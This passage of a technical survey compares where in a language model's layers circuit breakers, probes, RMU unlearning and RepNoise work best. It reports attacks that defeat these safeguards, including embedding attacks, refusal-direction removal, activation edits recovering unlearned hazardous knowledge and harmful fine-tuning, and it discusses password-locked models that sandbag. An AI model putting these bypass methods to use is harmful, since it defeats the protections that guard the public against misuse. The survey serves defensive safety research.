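Here v_s is the change in the activations on safe text and v_u is the change on unsafe text. Training keeps v_s small and makes v_u large. C is the average cosine similarity among the new activations on different unsafe prompts, and raising it moves them towards a common refusal-like response. K measures how far the model's next-word probabilities on safe prompts have moved from the original ones. The second term keeps rewarding greater distance, whereas the rerouting loss stops falling once the activations are at right angles to the original ones.

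They tried the unsafe part of the loss at early, middle and late layers of Mistral, with six random combinations of the other settings. Applying it at late layers gave the lowest attack success but took more tuning to keep the model's general ability high. The final version measures v_u from layer 20 to the last layer and v_s at every layer. In separate trials, they took activations from different points within a layer, such as before or after attention, and saw little difference.

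This is the most direct evidence about target layers for circuit-breaking methods, and it suggests targeting layers later than 10 and 20. But the researchers published the comparison only as a plot, for one model, and with a loss that behaves differently from the cosine loss. They also varied only the target layers and kept adapters in every linear layer throughout. Training can make the change anywhere before a late target layer, so the result doesn't show that late weights are the ones to update.

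*TraceRouter++* (2026) argues for early intervention instead. This defence uses a sensitivity score to choose a layer, then realigns selected pathways inside the model, starting from that layer. Starting at the score's first local peak protected models better than starting at its highest peak. However, the first peak can still be some way into the network, and realigning pathways is a different operation from pushing activations away from their old values. The two findings therefore don't contradict each other, but together they don't give developers a general rule for where to intervene.

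Across eight attacks, the average attack success rate against RepBend was 3.3% on Mistral and 3.1% on Llama-3, compared with 11.7% and 8.0% against the released circuit breakers. The gap was wider when Yousefpour and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-3's weights, as Arditi and colleagues had done. Harmful requests then succeeded 80.3% of the time on the original model, 33.8% with circuit breakers and 5.9% with RepBend. These improvements can't all be attributed to the later layers, because the loss and the training data changed too.

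### Probes that only read activations

A developer could also leave the activations alone and stop the reply when they look harmful. Zou and colleagues trained harmfulness probes to do this, using the same harmful and retained text as for rerouting. The probes read layer 16 of Mistral and the last layer of Llama-3 at every token of the reply. If a probe flagged any token, the system replaced the reply with a refusal. The researchers set the threshold so that the probes interrupted about as many harmless conversations as rerouting did. They tried a linear probe and a small neural network, and averaged attack success over five settings:

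| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Neural-network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The neural-network probe performed nearly as well as rerouting on Mistral, and slightly better under the embedding attack (13.0% against 15.7%). For a developer who serves the model from its own machines, that is a strong result for a method that takes so little compute.

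But the probes faced an easier test, because none of the attacks was adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knew about the probe could search for an input that both produces a harmful answer and keeps the probe's score low. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and leave testing against adaptive attacks to later work. They also suggest using both defences together. Circuit breakers change the activations so much that a probe could detect when they trip, and the system could then replace the gibberish with a clear message.

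A later detector suggests how many layers such a system needs to read. In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), layer 18 alone separated jailbreaks from other prompts with a near-perfect score of 0.992. Adding layer 32 raised the score to 0.996 and the share of attacks detected from 97.6% to 99.4%. Reading five layers worked no better than reading three. The attack directly suppressed refusal at layer 18, so that layer's high score may be specific to this attack. An attack on another layer could leave traces elsewhere.

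### A stronger attack on the embeddings

The original tests of rerouting included an attack on the input embeddings, which succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3. In July 2024, outside researchers made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and reached a 100% success rate on circuit breaker models without further tuning. The success rate of an optimisation attack is only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, and the original rates were far below what was possible.

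The attack requires gradients through the whole network, so in practice the attacker needs the weights. The re-evaluation removes the evidence that circuit breakers protect against an attacker with this much access, who could in any case download the original Llama-3 or Mistral. It doesn't show that circuit breakers make a model easier to attack, because the attack also worked on the undefended models, usually even in its weaker version. The results for attacks that use only prompts still stand.

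The success rate of embedding attacks also varies a great deal with how the defender trained the model. Yousefpour and colleagues measured 21.7% on the released Mistral circuit breaker, but 55.8% on the one they trained themselves. Against RepBend, the same attack succeeded 2.5% of the time on Mistral and 3.3% on Llama-3. A different embedding attack, designed to preserve the prompt's meaning, succeeded against RepBend 23.8% of the time on Mistral and 39.1% on Llama-3. RepBend's low figures therefore probably depend as much on the attack as on the defence.

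*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) addresses embedding attacks through training. Its loss generalises those of circuit breakers and RepBend and separates harmful from harmless activations more explicitly. The training also searches for difficult harmful activations instead of relying on those that ordinary text produces. The method improved robustness to both prompt and embedding attacks without reducing general ability. Attackers can still respond with a stronger search, as they did in 2024.

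### Fixed edits to a rerouted model

An attack on embeddings computes a new input for each request. It would take less work to find one edit to the activations and apply it every time, as in the removal of the refusal direction. In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King tested such edits on rerouted models in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*.

They studied models that hide what they can do. A password-locked model answers multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt contains a password, and wrongly if it doesn't. To unlock it, they found the direction v that separates activations with the password from those without, then set the position along v to its unlocked value t:

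h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv

For instance, if v is (0, 1) and t is 5, the activation (2, −3) becomes (2, 5). The edit is the same for every question, so it can't supply any answers. Le and colleagues applied it at up to five layers and measured how much of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy it closed. If a model scores 10% when locked and 90% when unlocked, closing 99% of the gap raises its locked score to about 89%.

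Across 11 models with plain locks, the edit closed 94% to 101% of the gap. The researchers then trained representation rerouting on top of the lock in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The same edit closed −11% of the gap in this model, so accuracy fell slightly below the locked level. Fine-tuning, which had opened the plain locks, closed at most 19% of the gap.

Rerouting blocked access to the knowledge without erasing it. With the password, accuracy stayed within four percentage points of the original ceiling, and removing the rerouting adapter restored the plain lock.

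Le and colleagues also fitted a richer transformation that moved the whole activation to roughly where it would be in the unlocked model. It left an error of only 0.01 along the direction that controls the lock, but it still recovered nothing. They attribute this to the adapters acting again on every forward pass, the computation the model repeats for each new token. An edit may restore the right activations at one layer, but the adapted layers after it reroute them again.

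This explanation fits with later layers being able to cancel a change and, if correct, would give rerouting an advantage over a runtime hook at a single layer. But the evidence is indirect. The plain lock is also a set of trained weights that acts on every pass, so repetition alone can't explain the difference. The editable layers ran from about a third of the way through the model to the last, and a late edit has few adapted layers after it. A sharper test would switch off only the adapters after the edited layer. If the explanation is right, the edit should then start to work.

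The result was also less clear-cut on a rerouted model that another group had released. When Le and colleagues looked only at the scores for the answer letters, the edit seemed to close 89% of the gap. But much of the text the model then wrote was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the figure to 35%, so the edit had a real effect but fell well short of unlocking the model. They limit their claim to the fixed edits they tried and note that embedding attacks tailored to each input do break circuit breakers.

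## Choosing the layers for unlearning

Rerouting blocks a model's access to knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights, as Le and colleagues showed by removing the adapter. Unlearning has the more ambitious goal of erasing the knowledge itself, so that a jailbreak cannot recover it.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the usual test of hazardous knowledge and RMU, the unlearning method that most later work builds on. The test includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The questions cover topics close to dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous details would help attackers.

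### The RMU loss

RMU trains on hazardous text, which it should forget, and ordinary text, which it should retain. Let h be the new model's activation for a token at the target layer, and h₀ the original model's activation for the same token. The loss has two terms:

L_forget = average of ‖h − cu‖² over hazardous tokens

L_retain = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over ordinary tokens

L = L_forget + αL_retain

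Here u is a random vector of length 1, which the researchers draw once and keep fixed. The number c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets how strictly training preserves the model's handling of ordinary text.

Suppose the stream has two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token at (2, 1) contributes 4² + 7² = 65 to the loss. If training moves an ordinary token from (1, 3) to (1.1, 3), the squared distance is 0.01, but Li and colleagues used an α of 1,200 for the model Zephyr-7B, which makes the penalty 12. Small changes to the activations on ordinary text therefore add substantially to the loss.

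The entries of the random direction u are all drawn from between 0 and 1, so none is negative, and two separate draws point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The exact direction doesn't seem to matter much. An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards those of a novice in the subject, and the researchers found that the gain came from making the activations larger.

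### Hazardous text, layer by layer

Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. With layer 7 as the target, a question about a dangerous virus passes through the unlearned model as follows:

1. Layers 0 to 4 process it exactly as before.
2. The MLPs of layers 5, 6 and 7, the only weights that RMU updates, write a large vector into the stream at the hazardous tokens.
3. By the end of layer 7, the stream at those tokens has moved towards cu, whatever the question was.
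4. Layers 8 to 31 still have their original weights, but they receive an input that contains much less information about the question. The reply is often gibberish.

The value of c determines how completely the push overwrites the question. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) found in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that a larger c brought the activations closer to u and lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions faster, but did more damage to general knowledge. The unlearned model also gave its highest-scoring next token a lower score, which suggests that it was less confident.

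The original results look very good. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after unlearning, where guessing gives 25%:

| Model | Target layer | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Virology questions in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

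Accuracy on a third set of questions, about chemical weapons, barely changed. RMU hadn't targeted that subject, so the drops elsewhere don't come from a general loss of ability. However, the last column shows that RMU also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology, which is mostly harmless.

### Why a fixed push fades in deeper layers

The norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth, as each layer adds to it. A change of fixed size is therefore larger relative to the stream in an early layer than in a late one.

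Dang and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B by moving the target layer from 3 to 31 while keeping c at 6.5. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but did little from layer 11 on. In the early layers, the activations on hazardous text started out shorter than 6.5. Training lengthened them until they approached the target, and the forget loss fell. From layer 11 on, they were already longer than 6.5, and training didn't change their length. Reaching the target would have meant cancelling most of what the preceding layers had added, and the three updated layers apparently couldn't do that without disturbing ordinary text.

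Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed length c with a multiple of the original activation's length:

L_forget = average of ‖h − β‖h₀‖u‖²

They tried β at 2, 3, 5 and 10, and reported results for 5. With β at 5, the target has length 10 if a token's activation has length 2 at layer 7, and length 200 if the activation has length 40 at layer 20. With c fixed at 6.5, the target would be about three times as long as the first activation but only a sixth as long as the second.

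Plain RMU therefore fails in deeper layers partly because c is not adjusted for them. Li and colleagues set c to 300 for both Yi-34B and Mixtral. A developer could tune c by hand at every layer, but Adaptive RMU makes the search much smaller because one value of β can work for all layers.

At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered biosecurity accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for plain RMU in the same study. Its MMLU accuracy was also lower, at 55.0% compared with 56.8%. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, Adaptive RMU lowered biosecurity accuracy by 15.6 points more than plain RMU did.

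### What the layer sweeps found

Li and colleagues tried every target layer from the third to the last and settled on early ones, about a quarter of the way through each model. They didn't publish scores for the layers they rejected. Dang and colleagues did, for Adaptive RMU on three more models with 32 layers each. The table gives biosecurity accuracy, then MMLU, for some of the target layers:

| Target layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
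|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.8 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 |
| 3 | 65.0 / 60.1 | 46.4 / 60.7 | 28.0 / 54.5 |
| 5 | 35.2 / 59.4 | 28.2 / 59.7 | 27.6 / 54.9 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 10 | 27.1 / 53.7 | 65.1 / 61.8 | 26.1 / 47.4 |
| 13 | 26.0 / 57.0 | 65.2 / 61.5 | 37.7 / 55.9 |
| 17 | 30.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 56.7 |
| 21 | 41.0 / 59.3 | 33.7 / 60.8 | 42.0 / 58.1 |
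| 25 | 39.2 / 59.4 | 69.6 / 61.9 | 57.5 / 58.6 |
| 31 | 64.8 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 58.2 |

Layer 7 works well in all three models, which supports the original choice. The other layers that work vary by model. Layers 10 to 13 work well in Yi-6B but fail in Llama-3-8B, where layers 17 and 21 work.

Some neighbouring layers also give very different results. In Yi-6B, biosecurity accuracy was 26.1% with layer 7 as the target, 63.3% with layer 8 and 26.2% with layer 9. The layer 8 result probably reflects a failed training run rather than a special property of that layer. A sweep that tries each layer only once can therefore rule out a good layer.

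How well a layer works also depends on the subject being unlearned. Targeting layer 3 removed Mistral-7B's biosecurity knowledge but lowered its cybersecurity accuracy only from 44.1% to 42.1%.

Scaling the push does not make unlearning work well in the last few layers. One plausible reason is that the model answers a multiple-choice question at the question's last token. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) reviews research on how models recall facts. That research finds that information about a fact's subject is strongest in earlier layers and that the last token becomes important in middle to late ones. By layer 25, the model may already have moved the information it needs from the hazardous words to the last token, so scrambling those words comes too late. Nobody has tested this explanation on RMU.

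### Private data and toxicity

Early layers suit hazardous knowledge, but two studies of other targets favour different placements.

Dosajh and Sanghi, in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used Adaptive RMU to remove invented stories, fake personal details such as phone numbers, and real documents from models that the contest's organisers had trained to memorise them. They tried every run of three consecutive layers in a 16-layer model with one billion weights. The contest averaged three scores, each between 0 and 1:

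- The task score combines forgetting the chosen texts with remembering similar ones.
- The membership score measures resistance to membership inference, an attack that uses the model's loss on a text to tell whether the text was in its training data. A score of 1 means that the attacker can only guess.
- The third score is accuracy on MMLU.

| Updated layers | Task score | Membership score | MMLU | Average |
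|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.547 | 0.062 | 0.244 | 0.284 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.637 | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.419 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.631 | 0.362 | 0.265 | 0.419 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.243 | 0.268 |
| 12 to 14 | 0.565 | 0.835 | 0.261 | 0.554 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.538 | 0.747 | 0.258 | 0.515 |

The middle layers gave the best task scores, but the later ones resisted membership inference much better. Dosajh and Sanghi chose layers 12 to 14 because the gain in resistance outweighed the loss in task score. A developer who doesn't care whether outsiders can detect the training data would choose layers 5 to 7 based on the same results.

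They also credit the middle layers with retaining more general knowledge, but the MMLU scores can't show that. All the scores lie between 0.229 and 0.265, and guessing gives 0.25, so the small model barely had any measurable general knowledge to lose.

Dosajh and Sanghi suggest that specific facts such as phone numbers are easier to remove from late layers, while hazardous knowledge needs deeper understanding and is easier to remove from early layers. But the work on specific facts and the work on hazardous knowledge also differ in model size, measure of success and how the model learned the material. Dosajh and Sanghi used layers 24 to 26 for the 7-billion-parameter model without a sweep, so the evidence for late layers comes from one small model.

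Toxicity, the tendency to produce abusive language, seems to need a different loss as well as different layers. When Atil and colleagues applied an RMU-style loss to it, toxic output fell by only 2 to 3%. They then trained a simple classifier at each of several layers to separate toxic from harmless text, and used its weights as that layer's toxicity direction. Most pairs of directions from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so no single direction describes toxicity throughout the network. Their new loss is

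L_forget = average over toxic texts of Σᵢ (hᵢ · dᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the activation at the last token in layer i and dᵢ is the toxicity direction there. Training pushes each activation to right angles with its own layer's direction. The main experiments updated nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. This cut toxicity by 6 to 24%, and an ablation over different sets of layers supported using several layers at dispersed depths.

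Comparing 2 to 3% with 6 to 24% doesn't measure the benefit of extra layers, because the loss also changed. A random target makes less sense for toxicity, since a toxic reply differs from a polite one mainly in style.

Results from the same study are a reason to be cautious about copying settings. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and general ability into one score. It rises as the model forgets more and keeps more of its ability, and is zero if its general ability is no better than guessing. On hazardous knowledge, RMU raised the score from 0.28 to 0.40 for Mistral-7B, but only from 0.27 to 0.28 for Olmo3-7B, and left Llama-3.1-8B at 0.29 and Qwen2.5-7B at 0.30. Adaptive RMU scored 0.00 on Mistral-7B, although Dang and colleagues had found that it worked well on that model. Better tuning might have changed these results.

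### Harmless prompts that contain forgotten terms

RMU has trouble separating hazardous knowledge from ordinary knowledge of the same field, whichever layer it targets. The retained text is usually a collection of Wikipedia articles, so training does little to protect knowledge such as introductory virology. Li and colleagues also collected ordinary biology papers and general computing texts, but found that RMU worked better with retained text clearly different from the hazardous text.

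Dang and colleagues tried those closer texts with Adaptive RMU on Zephyr-7B, and unlearning failed at nearly every target layer. It worked at layers 6 and 10, but MMLU fell from 58.1% to about 30%. The two kinds of text share many words (an average single-word overlap of 20.8% for biology and 27.5% for cybersecurity), and a loss that pulls similar text towards opposite targets is hard to minimize.

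Unlearning whole school subjects caused similar damage. When the researchers targeted economics at layer 7, accuracy on economics questions fell from 58.0% to 27.0%. Accuracy on MMLU subjects the model was meant to keep fell from 58.9% to 39.4% in these tests.

RMU also reacts strongly to individual words. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), once a prompt contains a term the model treats as hazardous, the activations stay distorted for every token that follows. A student who mentions a pathogen in an innocent question may therefore get nonsense for the rest of the reply.

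In a 2025 follow-up, *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang and co-authors compared forgotten terms to backdoor triggers, words that an attacker plants in training to make a model misbehave later. They found that even one forgotten term in a harmless question could disrupt an unlearned model. Their remedy, random noise augmentation, adds a little noise to activations on retained text during training so that the model learns to tolerate small disturbances. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the problem to the push, which treats every feature of the activation alike, and proposes changing only selected features.

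### Why the first prompt attacks failed

Li and colleagues used one biosecurity prompt and one cybersecurity prompt to test whether an optimised suffix could get hazardous answers out of Yi-34B. The attack, GCG, succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps. It produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing.

Dang and colleagues explain this result through gradients. GCG has to find out which changes to the prompt would bring the model closer to the harmful answer. It estimates this from the gradient of the attacker's loss J with respect to the input x, which passes through the target layer:

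∂J/∂x = (∂J/∂h)(∂h/∂x)

If unlearning has worked perfectly, h is close to cu for any hazardous prompt. Changing a word then hardly changes h, so ∂h/∂x is near zero and the attacker gets no useful information about which word to change.

The explanation is convincing, but it makes the result less reassuring, because a search that gets no information will fail whether or not a working prompt exists. Łucki and colleagues warn that noise-based methods can for this reason look misleadingly strong against standard GCG.

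### Recovering the knowledge with other attacks

Łucki and colleagues then tried a wider range of attacks on the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B. For comparison, they trained two more versions of the model. They trained one with DPO to refuse questions about the same topics, as in ordinary safety training. They trained the other with NPO (negative preference optimisation), which makes unwanted answers less likely, plus a term that protects retained text. The original model scored 64.4% on the biosecurity questions.

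| Access the attack uses | Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading activations | Converting each layer's stream into an answer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Writing the prompt | Optimised prefix, adapted to the defence | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Changing activations | Removing the direction that unlearning added | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
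| Changing weights | Deleting a small set of critical weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Changing weights | Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous texts | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Changing weights | Fine-tuning on 10 unrelated texts | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

RMU did best when the attacker could only read activations. This agrees with the original study, in which classifiers trained on the activations of any layer did only slightly better than guessing. Every attack that changed something recovered more knowledge under RMU than under either of the other two methods, one of which was ordinary refusal training.

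Part of that gap may come from damage that NPO and DPO did to the model's general ability, though. They had already lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 52.1% and 49.7% respectively, whereas RMU left it at 57.1%. A model damaged in this way can't recover its full biosecurity score, even if the attack removes the defence completely.

The prefix attack belongs on the prompt row because the prefix is only text, and the same prefix works on many questions. However, finding it required access to the model's weights. Łucki and colleagues cite other work in which attackers without that access recovered a moderate amount of knowledge from RMU models.

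Recovered accuracy also overstates how useful the model becomes to an attacker. The prefixes that recovered the most multiple-choice accuracy did not always restore fluent conversation. Other prefixes restored fluency, but the model's answers were often wrong and overconfident.

### Removal or suppression

The activation attack is the clearest evidence that RMU suppresses knowledge without removing it. Removing one direction from the activations adds no facts about biology, yet it restored the model's original accuracy, so the facts must still have been in the weights. Li and colleagues had suspected this, writing that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

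The choice of layers helps to explain why the recovery was so complete. RMU leaves the weights of layers 8 to 31 unchanged, so those layers work normally again once they get a normal input. Łucki and colleagues recovered all the knowledge by removing the directions at only layers 5, 6 and 7, and removing just the one at layer 7 brought accuracy to 56.7%. Against NPO and DPO, editing any single layer brought accuracy to 38% at most.

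Unlearning at a compact site is thus easy to train and easy to undo, at least when it pushes the activations for every hazardous prompt in the same direction. The cosine loss of circuit breakers has no fixed target, which may be one reason the rerouted model that Le and colleagues tested resisted a similar edit. That model was smaller and was trained to suppress a different kind of knowledge, so the two results aren't a fair comparison of the methods.

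The attack on activations worked best when the researchers could compare the unlearned model with the original. When they computed the directions from the unlearned model alone, they recovered 52.5% to 54.6%. Keeping the original private therefore helps a little, but an attacker can still recover most of the lost accuracy.

Fine-tuning needs even less knowledge of the defence. The ten unrelated texts came from the retained biology papers, which Li and colleagues had chosen to exclude the hazardous topics, so they could hardly have retaught the model that material. MMLU fell by less than two points, and with 1,000 such texts all three models recovered fully. Li and colleagues designed RMU for providers who keep the weights on their own machines, and they reported that fine-tuning on the hazardous cybersecurity text reversed it. A developer who wants to release the weights needs a defence trained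 to withstand relearning.

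## Making a weight change survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can bring back a behaviour without changing the weights that were edited to remove it. Suppose a model refuses when its final residual stream has at least 2 units along the refusal direction, and a developer trains layer 5 to write 3 units along that direction on harmful requests. If an attacker then trains layer 28 to subtract 2 units, only 1 remains and the model complies, even though layer 5 is unchanged. The attacker only has to cancel the edit's effect on the output, and can do that in many places in a deep network.

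Unlearning has the same weakness when it leaves the knowledge in the weights, which is why fine-tuning on ten unrelated texts was enough to undo RMU. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a linear classifier to tell a model's activations on memorised texts from its activations on paraphrases, then tested it on a memorised text left out of its training. Four unlearning methods, including RMU, greatly changed what the small model Pythia-70M wrote, but the classifier could still pick out the memorised texts. This doesn't prove that the texts can be recovered, because the signal the classifier detects is partly separate from the model's ability to recite them. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction the classifier relied on, the model still recited almost as well as before.

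### Hostile and benign fine-tuning

In hostile fine-tuning, the attacker picks data to restore the behaviour, such as harmful requests with compliant answers or a sample of the forgotten material. In benign fine-tuning, a customer trains the model for an ordinary job without regard to the safeguard. Benign fine-tuning can also do a lot of damage. For example, training on harmless instructions undid most of DPO's protection in Qwen2.5-14B. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that had stopped producing certain names of fictional authors. Training it on similarly structured questions about other authors brought the names back.

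Benign fine-tuning also adds a requirement, because the customer's model has to learn the new job. A model that barely responds to any training would show very little relearning and be useless to the customer. Li and colleagues therefore measure how well a defended model learns new tasks, and train for it with a method called Update-Matched Unlearning. In each round, a copy of the model relearns the forgotten answers, and the system records the resulting weight change Δ. It then applies Δ both to the defended model θ and to a reference θ₀ that has the original unlearning but not the new defence. The loss is

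L = L_forget(θ + Δ) + λ · KL(θ₀ + Δ, θ + Δ)

where KL measures how far apart the two models' predictions are on retained text. Both models have received Δ, so the second term doesn't penalise what the defended model learned from it.

On two benchmarks, this lowered recovery by about 30 percentage points when the attacker trained on a tenth of the forgotten material, and by 9.9 points after benign fine-tuning. Accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points. When the reference did not receive Δ, recovery was about as low, but the model learned new tasks less well than with the original unlearning alone. A low relearning score is weak evidence of a good defence unless tests also show that the model can still learn.

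### The RepNoise freezing experiment

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed RepNoise for the case in which the attacker has the weights and the developer can no longer intervene. Its loss has three parts:

L = L_harmless + αL_noise − βL_harmful

L_harmless is the usual next-word loss on harmless text. L_harmful is the same loss on harmful text, and the minus sign means training raises it. L_noise is smallest when the activations on harmful text look like random noise. Training applies it layer by layer, whereas RMU targets a single layer.

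Rosati and colleagues defended Llama-2-7B-chat in this way, then fine-tuned it on harmful questions and answers from the BeaverTails dataset. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. With 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate they tried, the undefended model reached 0.74 and the defended one 0.12. A model defended without the noise term reached 0.70, so most of the reduction depended on that term.

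To find out which layers mattered, they repeated the defence with some layers frozen, meaning that the defensive training could not change them. They then attacked each model:

| Layers frozen during the defence | 1,000 examples, rate 3×10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, rate 3×10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples, rate 6×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Output matrix only | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
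| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Freezing layers 20 to 31 barely affects the defence. Freezing layers 10 to 20 leaves a defence that holds against the weakest attack but largely fails against the two stronger ones. Freezing layers 0 to 10 leaves no defence, and under the weakest attack the model is more harmful than an undefended one (0.73 versus 0.47).

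One cell in the table doesn't fit the idea that the defence depends on the last layer. Under the attack with 10,000 examples, freezing only the last layer gave 0.67, but freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the last layer, gave 0.13. Both numbers should be high if the idea is right. Results may vary a lot from run to run, and the table gives one number per cell with no measure of spread. The gap between 0.10 and 0.73 is too large and too consistent to dismiss as run-to-run variation, but 0.55 should be treated with some caution.

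### What remains of the depth claim

Rosati and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs depth, meaning that it removes information about harmful text across all layers. Their table supports a narrower claim, since freezing 12 of the 32 layers barely weakened the defence. It must be able to change the early layers and, against stronger attacks, the middle ones. The order of computation probably explains this. Changing the weights of layer 5 also changes the activations at layer 25, so training can add noise late in the network without updating any late weights. If layers 0 to 10 are frozen, their activations on harmful text stay unchanged, and an attacker can still use them.

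The experiment also doesn't show that a defence in the early layers lasts. Rosati and colleagues found that higher learning rates and more data can defeat RepNoise, that it is sensitive to its training settings, and that switching the attack to a different set of harmful questions can break it. Protection learned from harmful questions didn't carry over to attacks that train the model to write toxic text. Benign training can also weaken the defence. After the defended model had learned one harmless writing task, the weakest attack raised its harmfulness score to 0.27, although after four other tasks the score stayed at 0.08 or below.

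In outside tests by Che and colleagues, RepNoise and several other defences also failed to withstand relearning consistently, as Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*. The depth claim therefore holds only as a comparison between versions of one defence under the same moderate attacks. It is a reason to let defensive training reach the early layers, but not to trust the resulting defence against a determined attacker.

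### Freezing safety layers during the attack

A provider that runs the fine-tuning on its own machines can also freeze some layers while the customer's data trains the rest. SPPFT (safely partial-parameter fine-tuning), proposed in 2025, freezes a band of middle layers, called safety layers, that help a model tell malicious requests from ordinary ones. The tests used ordinary instructions and data with a planted backdoor, but did not include an attacker who knew which layers were frozen.

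Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on up to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, which cut refusal from above 90% to nearly zero. To find the depth at which refusal could be recovered, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and, at one layer, replaced the fine-tuned model's whole residual stream with the original's, for the prompt and every token of the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, this restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful requests at layer 12 and on 77% to 91% at layer 15.

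All the weight changes after layer 15 were still in place during this test, so they can't stop the model from refusing if the stream is intact at layer 15. Layers 0 to 15 therefore look like the part to protect.

Lee and colleagues froze slightly more than that, layers 0 to 17, and repeated the attack with 100 examples. Refusal again fell to 1% or less. The same kind of freeze, placed at each model's own measured depth, left refusal at 3% or less in all six models. When they looked for the recovery depth again in Llama, it had moved:

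| Layers frozen during the attack | First layer where restoring the stream restores refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0 to 5 | 15 |
| 0 to 11 | 15 to 18 |
| 0 to 17 | 27 to 28 |
| 0 to 23 | 29 to 30 |
| 0 to 27 | 30 or later |

When some layers are frozen, the damage moves beyond the first layer the attacker can change. In one model, with layers 0 to 17 frozen, it moved ten layers up. In the other five models, it moved to between two and nine layers above the frozen part.

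### Why the location of refusal does not match the damage

The first attack on Llama changed weights throughout the network, including layers 18 to 31, even though its effect on refusal was complete by layer 15. The amount of weight change at a layer is therefore a poor guide to where refusal broke. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples from 50 to 100, the weight changes moved deeper in all four models they measured, but the average recovery depth did not change.

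The recovery depth also doesn't mark where the model produces its refusal signal. In the unattacked models, the last layer to write along the refusal direction came after the recovery depth in two models and before it in two. Removing that direction from the activations at the final layer alone eliminated refusal. The signal has to reach the output, so an attacker can remove it at any point along the way. Protecting the layers that produce refusal doesn't help if a later layer can still erase the signal.

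An attacker who could train only the last one or two layers still cut refusal to 13% or less in four of the six models. Refusal stayed higher in the two OLMo-2 models, and the 13B version still refused 90% to 96% of harmful requests when only its last layer was trainable.

However, a model that has stopped refusing doesn't always give harmful answers. Qwen2.5-14B, attacked through its last layer, refused only 7% to 10% of harmful requests, but a separate safety classifier judged at most 3% of its replies unsafe. Attacks through the last few layers seem to remove the wording of a refusal more easily than they produce useful harmful answers. In all six models, attacks through the first four layers cut refusal to 32% or less, and the classifier judged at least half of the replies unsafe. Leaving early layers open to attack is therefore dangerous, which fits the RepNoise table.

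Freezing the located layers also improved safety more than the refusal rate shows. In OLMo-2-13B, it lowered the share of unsafe replies from around 90% to between 23% and 63%. Many of the replies contained no standard refusal phrase but repeated the request and called it illegal or unethical.

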